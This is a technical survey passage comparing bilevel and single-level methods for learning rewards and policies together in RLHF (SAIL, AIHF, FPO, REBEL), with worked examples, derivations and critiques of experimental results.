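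Zeng and colleagues report, again as learning curves, that their method reached clearly better sentiment than standard RLHF, which trained the reward model once and then froze it. It also beat the version that alternated between the two models but used only the direct term. The second result is more informative because both methods keep collecting comparisons from the current policy, so fresh data alone can't explain the gap. But the researchers set the temperature to zero for this experiment, so their fixed-temperature theorem doesn't cover it. The analyser also supplied both the training signal and the final score, so the result doesn't show whether people would have liked the tweets.

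### The price of a second policy

Training a second policy roughly doubles the resources needed for inner training. If the policy has a billion weights at 4 bytes each, then the weights, their gradient and the Adam optimiser's two running averages take 16 GB, about as much as the vectors for conjugate gradients. The second policy also needs its own trajectories and, in an actor-critic method, its own critic. All of this is ordinary training, so existing programs can do it without special support for second derivatives.

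Penalty methods can also require many more human judgements. Every training step of the second policy uses the gradient of the outer loss with respect to θ. In preference learning, that loss is an average over comparisons between the policy's own trajectories, so every step needs new comparisons. Methods based on the implicit formula need this gradient only once per reward update. If every outer-loss sample in Gaur and colleagues' batches were a human answer, reaching ε = 0.01 would take on the order of a million answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 700 on their robot tasks.

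The tweet experiment used a sentiment analyser to judge comparisons, so it didn't have to pay human judges. A program with human judges could reuse stored comparisons and weight each pair by how likely the second policy is to produce it. These weights become erratic as the second policy moves away from the one that generated the data. Without the weights, the program would again treat the comparisons as fixed.

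## Removing one of the two levels in language-model alignment

Penalty methods avoid second derivatives by training a second policy. A language model can be trained without that second policy if a whole response counts as a single action, because the formula for the optimal policy is then simple enough to solve for the reward. Substituting that reward into the outer loss leaves one optimisation problem, in the policy's weights alone. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses this substitution to train language models on responses they generate during training.

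### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

Let x be a prompt and y a response. The inner problem is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The weight β plays the part of the temperature τ. If the reference gives every response the same probability, the penalty is the entropy bonus again, up to a constant. The optimal policy is

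π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels:

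P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(βh), with h = log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced this substitution in 2023 as the basis of DPO. It gives every policy an implicit reward, β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference. A policy is always the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so the inner problem needs no solving. What remains of the bilevel problem is to minimise

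L(θ) = E[−log σ(βh_θ(x, y_w, y_l))],

where both responses come from π_θ, y_w is the one that people prefer and y_l is the other.

### SAIL's two gradient terms

The weights θ affect this loss through the predictions and through the responses that people compare. With ℓ for the loss on one comparison, the log-derivative identity gives

∇L(θ) = E[∇_θ ℓ] + E[ℓ · (∇_θ log π_θ(y₁|x) + ∇_θ log π_θ(y₂|x))].

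The first average is the gradient of DPO. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently gets wrong. The second average is PARL's data-shift term without the factor ∇θ*. DPO has no such term because it trains on stored comparisons, which don't change with θ. A program can compute both averages from ordinary gradients of log-probabilities.

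In the two-option example, with a reference policy that picks A half the time and β = 0.5, the implicit reward of A over B is 0.5θ. At θ = 2, the DPO term is 0.0033 and the score term is 0.013, for a total of 0.016. Dividing the total by β gives the derivative with respect to ν, 0.032, which equals the sum of the direct and indirect terms from the bilevel calculation.

Equation 10 in *SAIL* uses the preferred response's score twice and omits the rejected response's score. This looks like a misprint. As printed, the equation would give −0.024 instead of 0.013.

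The score term also changes where training ends. DPO on stored comparisons between A and B settles at θ = 1.69, where the implicit reward correctly predicts that people choose A 70% of the time and the policy picks A 84% of the time. SAIL's loss is lowest at θ ≈ 1.07, where the implicit reward predicts that people choose A only 63% of the time and the policy picks A 74% of the time. The minimum is there despite the wrong prediction because a more mixed policy produces more pairs that differ. The true reward isn't a stationary point in this example, although Ding and colleagues describe their procedure as converging to the ground truth. This shift should be weaker for language models, which seldom produce the same long response twice.

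A bad starting policy can do more damage. If it picks A less than about 14% of the time, gradient descent on SAIL's loss drives it towards always picking B, although people prefer A. This happens because a pair of identical responses has a loss of only 0.693, less than a confident wrong prediction about a mixed pair. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) claims the first convergence guarantees for the single-level objective. Its guarantee of fast convergence from any feasible starting point requires an additional KL penalty and further conditions. In the example, a strong enough penalty of this kind prevents the drift towards always picking B.

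### Labels from the policy itself

People would have to label new responses throughout training. Ding and colleagues also try to avoid the need for these human labels. The implicit reward predicts which of two responses people would prefer, so the policy can label some of the pairs by sampling from its own predictions. The gradient then gains a third term, because changing θ also changes these labels.

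Labels that the policy generates itself contain no new information about people. The expected loss on these pairs is the entropy of the policy's own predictions, which falls as the predictions become more confident, even if they are wrong. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, and they label 70% of a fixed set of comparisons while the policy labels the rest. Training then settles where the policy predicts that people choose A 79% of the time.

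Ding and colleagues tested three mixtures, each combining stored data with data from a new source. They ran their broadest search on Qwen1.5-0.5B (half a billion weights), using 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained Phi-3 (3.8 billion weights) and Llama-3 (8 billion) on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset about response quality. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a language-model judge chose the trained model's response over the preferred response in the dataset.

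| Method | New responses from | New labels from | Extra time over DPO (Qwen) | Win-rate gain over DPO (Qwen) | Win rate, Phi-3 | Win rate, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | None | None | None | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| SAIL-DDP | None | Policy | 12% | 3.9% | 40.9% | 36.4% |
| SAIL-DPP | Policy | Policy | 86% | 11.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| SAIL-DPR | Policy | Reward model | 189% | 11.4% | 42.3% | 47.2% |

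Generating new responses accounts for most of the improvement and much of the extra time. SAIL-DDP, which only relabels stored responses, did worse than DPO on Llama-3, even though it had the largest gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses (4.30, compared with 3.32 for DPO). Ding and colleagues suspect overfitting, but training a model on its own labels would also widen this gap by making its predictions more confident.

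On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the gains were smaller. Llama-3 scored 8.05 with DPO, 8.33 with SAIL-DPP and 8.61 with SAIL-DPR. Phi-3 scored 8.44 with DPO and 8.55 with SAIL-DPP, but the other two SAIL variants scored below DPO.

These results support training on fresh responses, but they give little evidence about whether the score term helps. Ding and colleagues used DPO as their main baseline and excluded iterative DPO, which also generates new responses but omits the score term. They also scaled down the added gradient terms. The exact gradient of the objective would give these terms a weight of 1, but the best settings used 0.2 or 0.3, and SAIL-DPP became unstable above 0.4. The method that worked was therefore closer to DPO with some fresh data than to the bilevel problem.

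### Rankings of more than two responses

The normaliser also cancels when people rank a whole list. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of each choice is proportional to exp(r). All the candidates answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) adds the same amount to every reward and cancels from these probabilities. With two responses, the loss is the same as DPO's.

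Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, use this model in an online algorithm called PL-SAIL, which samples K responses from the current policy and obtains a ranking of them. To protect the algorithm against wrong rankings, they change the loss to 1 − ρ times the loss on the observed ranking plus ρ times the loss on the worst possible ranking. Ten responses have 3.6 million possible rankings, but they prove that the worst one lists the responses from lowest to highest implicit reward, so a program can find it by sorting.

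For example, if three responses have implicit rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the loss is 1.15 when people rank them in that order and 2.65 when they rank them in reverse. At ρ = 0.1 the protected loss is 1.30. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar worst-case approach to the pairwise version of SAIL.

Sampling responses from the policy makes the optimisation harder here too. For policies whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, the loss on a stored set of rankings is convex, and Wu and colleagues prove convergence to a global optimum. When the policy generates the lists, the loss is no longer convex, and they prove convergence only to approximately stationary points. They report that protection had little effect when labels were clean but helped when labels were noisy. In online training, it made larger lists more reliable and improved scores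 from both a reward model and GPT-4. However, those online experiments still relied on a separate reward network to rank the responses.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

A different simplification keeps the reward model and both levels. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to expert demonstrations and stored comparisons together. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), maximises

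w · (log-likelihood of the demonstrations under π*) + (log-likelihood of the comparisons under r_ν),

where π* is the optimal policy for r_ν and w is a weight. The comparisons are fixed, so their part has an ordinary gradient. The demonstrations depend on ν only through the trained policy, which would normally call for the Hessian formula.

The soft-optimal policy removes that need, even in tasks with many steps. With a reference policy, its logarithm is

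log π*(a|s) = log π_ref(a|s) + (Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β.

Add this up over a demonstration, with discounting, and replace Q*(s, a) by r_ν(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)]. Each state's value now appears twice, once as the expected next value of the step before and once with a minus sign at its own step. On average over demonstrations the two cancel, and only the value of the starting state remains. The expected log-likelihood is therefore

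(1/β) (E_expert[Σ_t γ^t r_ν(s_t, a_t)] − E[V*(s_0)])

plus a constant that doesn't involve ν. The gradient of V*(s_0) is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients under π*, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is

(1/β) (E_expert[Σ_t γ^t ∇r_ν] − E_π*[Σ_t γ^t ∇r_ν]).

Gradient ascent raises the reward of the expert's behavior and lowers the reward of the policy's until the two behaviors match on average. Its gradient is the exact hypergradient at the inner optimum and contains no Hessian, mixed Jacobian or score terms. ML-IRL, the single-loop baseline in the Fisher-matrix experiments, uses the same gradient.

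In the worked example, the expert picks A 70% of the time and the policy picks it 88.1% of the time. The gradient of the loss is (0.881 − 0.7)/0.5, or 0.36 as before. Penalty methods also take the difference between two average reward gradients, but they multiply it by a large λ. Here the demonstrations replace the second policy and there is no λ. Estimating the hypergradient with a standard error of 10% takes about 960 demonstrations and as many draws from the policy, while the penalty method at λ = 100 needed 1.7 million pairs.

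*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024), a longer version of the paper, gives the gradient without the factor 1/β, though the factor appears in its proof. Omitting it only changes the effective value of w.

### Why combine the two kinds of data

Li and colleagues show that, for a single choice, the usual RLHF pipeline produces a policy that follows the sum of two rewards, one implied by the demonstrations behind the reference model and one by the comparisons. Suppose two options are equally good. A hundred demonstrations split evenly between them, but by chance one option wins six of ten comparisons. The pipeline's policy picks that option 60% of the time, the same rate as in the comparisons alone. AIHF pools the data, so it picks that option 56 times out of 110, or 51%.

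Adding the rewards also counts the same evidence twice. If demonstrations and comparisons both favoured A by 70% to 30%, the pipeline at β = 1 would pick A 84% of the time, compared with 70% for AIHF.

This agreement depends on using β consistently. If the comparison model divides rewards by β, both kinds of data in the worked example give ν ≈ 0.42. If it doesn't, the comparisons give ν ≈ 0.85 and the two kinds of data conflict. Li and colleagues include the division in their first statement of the comparison loss but omit it from the version they use in AIHF.

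When w is zero, the outer problem no longer involves the policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the method then reduces to ordinary two-step RLHF.

### Training both models together

AIHF alternates between improving the policy under the current reward and taking one gradient step on the reward. Each reward step uses a demonstration, a response from the current policy and a stored comparison. Li and colleagues prove that the squared gradient falls as 1/√K over K rounds. They assume that the environment is finite and that each policy step uses the current policy's exact Q-values, which PPO can only approximate.

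In the first AIHF experiments, Pythia language models of 160 million to 2.8 billion weights were trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, with 10,000 preferred responses as demonstrations. A separate reward model scored their responses. For the one-billion-weight model with 5,000 comparisons, AIHF scored 1.17 ± 0.16, standard RLHF 0.71 ± 0.09 and DPO 0.46 ± 0.09. Doubling the number of comparisons raised RLHF to 0.90 but AIHF only to 1.19, so AIHF's advantage over RLHF was larger with fewer comparisons.

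For Mistral-7B, they used about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. Their eight GPUs couldn't run PPO for a model this size, so they replaced it with online DPO. The reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the policy trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair. The table gives the average over six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

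| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.46% |
| DPO | 63.19% |
| Direct AIHF | 64.29% |
| AIHF | 64.75% |

Direct AIHF drops the inner problem and adds a demonstration term to the DPO loss. Its score suggests that most of AIHF's lead over DPO at this size comes from using both demonstrations and comparisons rather than from the second level. The remaining gap between AIHF and Direct AIHF is small, at 0.46 points, and Li and colleagues report no spread for these runs. By contrast, on the one-billion-weight Pythia model with 5,000 comparisons, Direct AIHF scored 0.75, far below AIHF's 1.17.

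Li and colleagues also tested three simulated robots, with demonstrations from a well-trained agent and comparisons between poor and mediocre behaviour. AIHF started from a random policy, while RLHF and a DPO-like method for multi-step tasks started from policies that already imitated the demonstrations. Over three runs, AIHF overtook both, and RLHF hardly improved on its starting policy. This setting favours AIHF, because a reward learned only from mediocre behaviour is little help in improving a policy that already performs better.

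### Where the substitutions fail

SAIL's equivalence holds only if the policy network can represent the optimal policy for the reward it needs to learn. Suppose again that one weight θ controls the choice in two equally common situations. People choose A 70% of the time in the first and 50% of the time in the second. A separate reward network could predict both rates correctly. The implicit reward is 0.5θ in both situations, so it has to predict the same rate for both, which is 60% if each situation has the same number of stored comparisons.

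AIHF can use such a reward network, but its gradient also assumes the policy is optimal. In the worked example, stopping the inner training early causes the same errors as it does with the Fisher matrix.

Without a reward network, developers also have nothing separate to inspect or use to train another model. They can compute the implicit reward from the policy and the reference model, but it may be a poor substitute. Li and colleagues compared three reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The implicit reward of a DPO model averaged 51%, close to chance. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model averaged 71% and AIHF's reward model averaged 73%, and most of AIHF's improvement was on reasoning.

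The cancellation in SAIL also depends on how text generation works. In a task with many steps, solving the soft-optimal formula for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V*(s) − γE[V*(s′)].

For a language model that writes one token at a time, the next state is the text so far plus the new token. The values therefore cancel along each response, apart from the value of the prompt, which both responses share. But when chance affects the next state, the value of the state that occurs differs from the expected value, and this difference does not cancel. Suppose two players make the same single move in a dice game, and one wins on a lucky roll. Their log-ratios are equal, so the substituted formula predicts that people will like both games equally, whatever the winner's reward.

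The demonstration gradient still works because it averages over many demonstrations, so good and bad luck cancel. They don't cancel in a preference loss, which depends on the outcome of each individual comparison. Even without chance, short clips are a problem because two clips of a robot usually start and end in different states. Their comparison therefore still contains four unknown values, and computing them requires solving the inner problem again.

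## Dropping the indirect term, and what is lost

Leaving out the indirect term takes the least computation. Ordinary iterative preference learning does this by retraining the reward model and the policy in turn, without differentiating through either. Most of the methods so far use this loop as their baseline. Whether omitting the term loses anything depends on how well the reward model can fit people's judgements, and on which of the two models we treat as responding to the other.

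### The case for alternating updates

In the alternating loop, each reward update uses one supervised gradient and each policy update uses one policy gradient. Neither update requires a Hessian, a linear system or a second policy. Either kind of training can also stop at any point, because neither update relies on the other model having converged.

The loop corrects some of the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, the policy produces more of it, people see it in the next comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it lower. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, suspect that reward models trained on large datasets from many sources average over those sources and give a weak signal. They refit the reward model to the current policy during training and report better alignment and faster convergence.

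In the two-option example, this correction is complete. The loop settles at ν = 0.85, where the reward model predicts people's choices correctly, and the policy picks A 84% of the time at τ = 0.5.

PARL's hypergradient also accounts for how predictable the comparisons are, so it would keep lowering ν until it reached about 0.54. As with SAIL's loss, the reward model would then predict that people choose A only 63% of the time. In this case, leaving out the indirect term gives a more accurate reward. Most of the experimental evidence favors keeping the term, since PARL, SoBiRL and the penalty methods all beat alternating baselines, but few of those experiments isolated its effect.

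### Putting the policy first

In PARL, the reward comes first and the policy responds. Gauthier and colleagues reverse this order. People judge the policy's responses, the reward model trains on those judgements, and its fitted weights ν*(θ) therefore depend on the policy. Economists call a game with a first mover and a responder a Stackelberg game. Here the policy is the leader and maximises

F(θ) = J(ν*(θ), θ),

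where J is the expected learned reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The follower's weights ν*(θ) minimise L(ν, θ), the average of the reward model's loss ℓ over the policy's responses plus a small penalty on large weights.

Implicit differentiation works as before, with the two models swapped. At the reward model's optimum, ∇_ν L is zero for every θ, which determines ∇ν*, and the chain rule then gives

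∇F(θ) = ∇_θ J − (∇²_θν L) (∇²_νν L)⁻¹ ∇_ν J.

The first part is the standard policy gradient. Gauthier and colleagues call the second part, including its minus sign, the parameter-steering term, because it describes how the policy steers the reward model's future weights. The Hessian now has one row and one column for each reward weight and none for the policy weights.

A more useful form comes from the log-derivative identity. The policy affects L only through the responses it generates, so

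∇²_θν L = E[∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) (∇_ν ℓ(x, y))ᵀ].

Now define the influence function of a response as

I(x, y) = −(∇²_νν L)⁻¹ ∇_ν ℓ(x, y).

Statisticians use this quantity to find how fitted weights would move if one data point counted slightly more. Let g be the average reward gradient over the policy's responses, which equals ∇_ν J. The steering term is then

E[(g · I(x, y)) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)].

This is an ordinary policy gradient with g · I(x, y) in place of the reward. Following the full gradient is therefore the same as training the policy on an effective reward, r_ν(x, y) + g · I(x, y). The second term is how much the average score would change if the response were given more weight in the reward model's training data.

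In the two-option example, the steering term is zero because the reward model fits people's choices exactly, whatever mix of pairs the policy produces. The term matters when the reward model can't fit all of their choices.

### A reward model that only measures length

Suppose A is now a short answer worth 1 to people, and B is an answer twice as long worth 0.5. The reward model measures only length and has one weight, ν, so it scores A at ν and B at 2ν. It is fitted to people's scores by least squares on the policy's own answers, and the policy trains with an entropy bonus at τ = 0.5.

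Whenever ν is positive, the long answer gets the higher score. Alternating updates settle at ν ≈ 0.34, where the policy picks the better answer only 34% of the time. The steering term would change the scores there as follows:

| | Short answer A | Long answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to people | 1 | 0.5 |
| Learned reward | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Steering correction, g · I | +0.37 | −0.19 |
| Effective reward | 0.71 | 0.48 |

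More short answers in the training data would raise ν, and more long ones would lower it. The correction is large enough to reverse the ranking, and a policy trained to convergence on the effective reward picks A 96% of the time.

That is better than 34%, but it is too high. A policy trained directly on people's values, with the same entropy bonus, would pick A 73% of the time. The foresighted policy picks A more often because short answers raise ν to 0.90, which increases the policy's own score. At that ν, the reward model would score a long answer at 1.8, more than three times its value to people. The leader's objective is still the learned reward, so the steering term can push the policy to inflate that reward as well as correct it.

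Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of the alternating loop. A reward model is usually accurate where it has plenty of data and inaccurate elsewhere. Policy training raises the predicted reward whether or not the prediction is accurate, so it moves the policy towards responses with large overestimates. Retraining the reward model may lower those scores, but by then the policy produces other responses that the data cover poorly.

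They prove a version of this for a simple case. The policy outputs a vector y, the reward model scores it as w · y, and a penalty with weight β discourages long vectors. The policy's best output is w/β, which points in the same direction as w. The reward model then trains only on data along that direction, so its updates change the length of w but never its direction. Under conditions on the step size and the utility function, the loop converges to a point beyond the best one on that line. The proof assumes that the policy reaches its exact optimum in every round.

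### Foresighted policy optimisation and TracIn

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds γ times the steering correction to the policy's reward. The exact correction contains an inverse Hessian, so they make three approximations:

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix.
2. Replace g, the average reward gradient, with the reward gradient of the response itself.
3. Use the reward model's current weights in place of fully trained ones.

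What remains is

−∇_ν r_ν(x, y) · ∇_ν ℓ(x, y).

This is a case of TracIn, a 2020 method by Garima, Frederick Liu, Satyen Kale and Mukund Sundararajan, which estimates a training example's effect on a prediction from the dot product of their gradients. Up to the step size, the expression is how much one training step on a response changes that response's own score. FPO thus uses a one-step lookahead through the reward model, much as Meta-Reward-Net uses one through the Q-function.

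For a squared-error loss, the correction equals −(r − U)‖∇_ν r‖², where U is the response's true value to people. It lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises the reward of underrated ones. In the length example, it is +0.66 for A and −0.68 for B. Both corrections have the right sign but are larger than the exact ones, so γ has to set the scale. Gauthier and colleagues used values of γ from 0.005 to 350 in different experiments.

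This "relaxed" correction requires U for every response the policy generates, which a real system doesn't have. The paper's first version avoids this by dropping the factor r − U and penalising every response by ‖∇_ν r‖². In the length example, that would penalise long answers even if people preferred them. The revised version instead uses a lookahead estimate based on the reward model's last update. If the update reduced a response's lead over a reference response, the reward model had probably scored it too high.

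### Controlled tests

The first simulation used a linear reward model and vectors with 50 entries, only three of which matter to people. With alternating updates, the policy increasingly used the other 47 entries to earn reward, and its true utility fell. FPO brought the policy close to the best output.

In the second experiment, vectors had ten entries and the reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each of the 4,000 rounds consisted of 15 policy steps and a reward-model update on a buffer of the 50 latest samples. The standard policy first approached the best output and then drifted away, while FPO converged to it. The result held across five random seeds.

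These comparisons favour FPO for a reason unrelated to foresight. The relaxed correction contains U, so its gradient moves the policy directly towards higher true utility, while the baseline policy gets information about U only through the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues report similar gains from the penalty without U in the second simulation, and this result is better evidence for the method.

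They also found two ways to improve the standard loop without FPO. Enlarging the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Keeping all the data did too, and the standard loop then approached the optimum with the small network, although increasing the buffer from 1 to 500 samples didn't help consistently. The collapse in the main test therefore depends partly on discarding old data, whereas the loop of Christiano and colleagues trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

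The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that each policy has exactly one best-fitting reward model. To check this, Gauthier and colleagues computed the loss's Hessian at 81 points during the second simulation. It had a negative eigenvalue at every point, the lowest being −10.2. Where the loss isn't strongly convex, the formula no longer describes how a unique minimum moves as the policy changes. With a large network, the weights that training finds can also depend on the initial weights and the order of the data, and the theory doesn't cover how the policy affects which weights training finds.

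The policy gradients from the inverse-Hessian correction and the TracIn version had an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction, and the similarity was above 0.9 at 93% of the checkpoints. The approximation therefore closely follows the formula in this small network. But the assumption behind the formula fails at every checkpoint, so the agreement doesn't show that either gradient predicts what retraining would do.

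### The Llama experiment

To test the method on language, Gauthier and colleagues used low-rank adapters to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion weights. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, a smaller language model, with only its last layer trainable. A frozen copy of the same Llama model replaced human judges and scored each response by the probability it assigned to the text.

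Each of the 500 rounds used one prompt from UltraFeedback:

1. The policy generated eight responses of up to 32 tokens, and the frozen model generated a reference response.
2. The standard method selected the response with the highest learned reward. FPO selected the one with the highest sum of learned reward and correction.
3. The reward model trained on the frozen model's preference between the selected response and the reference.
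4. The policy trained to imitate the selected response.

Both models accumulated gradients over four rounds, so each received about 125 updates. The policies then answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without being told which policy wrote them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
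|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard loop | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard loop | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The second row matters most in practice, because only lookahead FPO works without true preferences for every candidate. A one-sided test of lookahead FPO's lead gives p = 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. These tests measure only the variation between questions. All training used a single random seed, so another run could easily change a lead this small. The penalty from the paper's first version did even worse, with 140 wins and 135 losses under a different judge.

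The lookahead estimate itself worked well. It matched the sign of the reward model's true overconfidence for 93% of candidates, and for more than 99% of those with above-median error. It changed the selected response in 45% of rounds.

The relaxed version's larger lead is harder to interpret. The frozen judge was the policy's own starting model, so responses to which it assigned high probability were close to what the policy wrote before training. The relaxed correction uses that judge directly and may have kept the policy closer to its starting point. A comparison with the untrained model would help settle this, but the results include only the three trained policies. The relaxed policy also declines to answer in several of the published examples, and the judge was instructed to penalize confident errors.

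FPO adds one gradient calculation per response, and Gauthier and colleagues don't report timings against the standard loop. In this experiment the addition took almost no extra computation, since the gradient of a linear last layer is just its input. A fully trainable reward model would need a backward pass for every candidate, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces the score.

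Training only the last layer also avoids the problem of nonconvexity, because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the weights of a linear layer. That layer has fewer than a thousand weights, so inverting its Hessian would take well under a second. The experiment therefore doesn't test the nonconvex case or a model large enough that inverting the Hessian takes a lot of computation.

### Nested updates and a regulariser

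Jacob Makar-Limanov, Arjun Prakash and colleagues introduced the ordering in which the policy moves first in a 2024 workshop paper, STA-RLHF. According to Gauthier and colleagues, STA-RLHF uses a nested gradient algorithm and does not derive the steering term analytically. In a nested algorithm, the follower trains until it is close to its best response before the leader takes another step.

Nesting and steering solve different problems. Prakash and colleagues, some of whom also wrote STA-RLHF, list them as separate changes to actor-critic training: nested updates for the critic and a hypergradient for the actor. Nesting keeps the reward model up to date, which the steering formula requires, but doesn't account for how the policy's responses will change the reward. In the length example, the reward model already fits the policy's answers as well as it can in every round, yet the policy picks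 the better answer only 34% of the time.

Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, keep the reward first but replace the hypergradient with a regulariser. They start from the penalty formulation, which charges the policy for its shortfall in return. Assuming that rewards are never negative, they then drop the return of the second policy from the penalty. This leaves a lower bound on the original objective:

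maximise E[log-likelihood of people's choices] − λ V(ν),

where V(ν) is the optimal return under reward ν. In practice, the program uses the return of the current policy. Its gradient with respect to ν is an expected sum of reward gradients along the policy's trajectories, so the regulariser requires no Hessian and no extra human labels. The algorithm otherwise alternates between reward and policy training.

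As derived, the regulariser lowers the return that the reward model assigns to the current policy. But Chakraborty and colleagues, who call the regulariser the agent's preference, say it favours a reward that gives the current policy a higher return, so that the new reward stays close to the previous one. We can't tell which is right from the printed equation for reward learning, because it also minimises the likelihood of people's choices, which must be a sign error.

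The sign makes a considerable difference. In the two-option example with λ = 0.1, the derived version settles at ν ≈ 0.52, where the policy picks A 74% of the time. With the opposite sign, ν settles at about 1.35 and the policy picks A 94% of the time. Comparisons of equal length also do not determine the zero point of the reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes the regulariser but not the likelihood, so either version would shift all rewards without limit unless something bounds them.

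*REBEL* reports learning curves for the simulated Walker and Cheetah robots, with programs as teachers and three runs per method. REBEL reached higher true returns than PEBBLE, with or without SURF, and needed fewer samples. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the gain to the regulariser. The comparison supports adding the regulariser to the alternating loop, but the paper does not make the term's sign clear, so it is hard to know which effect on the reward produced the improvement.

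### Which model should lead

In PARL and *REBEL*, Chakraborty and colleagues treat the reward as the designer's choice and the policy as the result of that choice. The penalty methods of Shen, Zeng and their colleagues use the same order, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also studies the game from the reward model's side. Gauthier and colleagues consider the opposite order natural for iterative RLHF, because the policy generates the data before the reward model trains on it.

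Both descriptions fit the same loop, since the two models are updated in turn, each in response to the other. The choice of leader determines which model's response the gradient accounts for, which objective it optimises, and which calculations require a lot of compute.

| | Reward model leads | Policy leads |
|---|---|---|
| Outer objective | Agreement with people's judgements | Learned reward after retraining |
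| Omitted by alternating updates | The policy's response to a new reward | The reward model's response to new data |
| Hessian in the exact formula | d_θ by d_θ | d_ν by d_ν |
| Inner training | Reinforcement learning on sampled trajectories | Supervised learning on labelled responses |
| Needed for each exact outer update | A newly trained policy | New labels and a refitted reward model |

The curvature is easier to estimate when the policy is the upper-level problem and the reward model is the lower-level one. The reward model's Hessian comes from a supervised loss, so its products with vectors can be computed on a fixed batch of labelled responses, without the score terms that make the policy's Hessian so noisy. This clearly reduces computation when the reward model is small. If the reward model is as large as the policy, its Hessian is just as large as the policy's, and the cost of new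 human labels for every policy update may outweigh the reduction in computation.

The two orders also lead to different policies. In the original two-option example, the policy picks A 84% of the time when it leads, the same as with alternating updates, and 74% when the reward model leads. In the length example, the policy picks the better answer 96% of the time when it leads. When the reward model leads with its squared prediction error as the outer loss, that falls to 33%, slightly worse than with alternating updates, because the reward model can reduce its error by steering the policy toward long answers, which it predicts more accurately.
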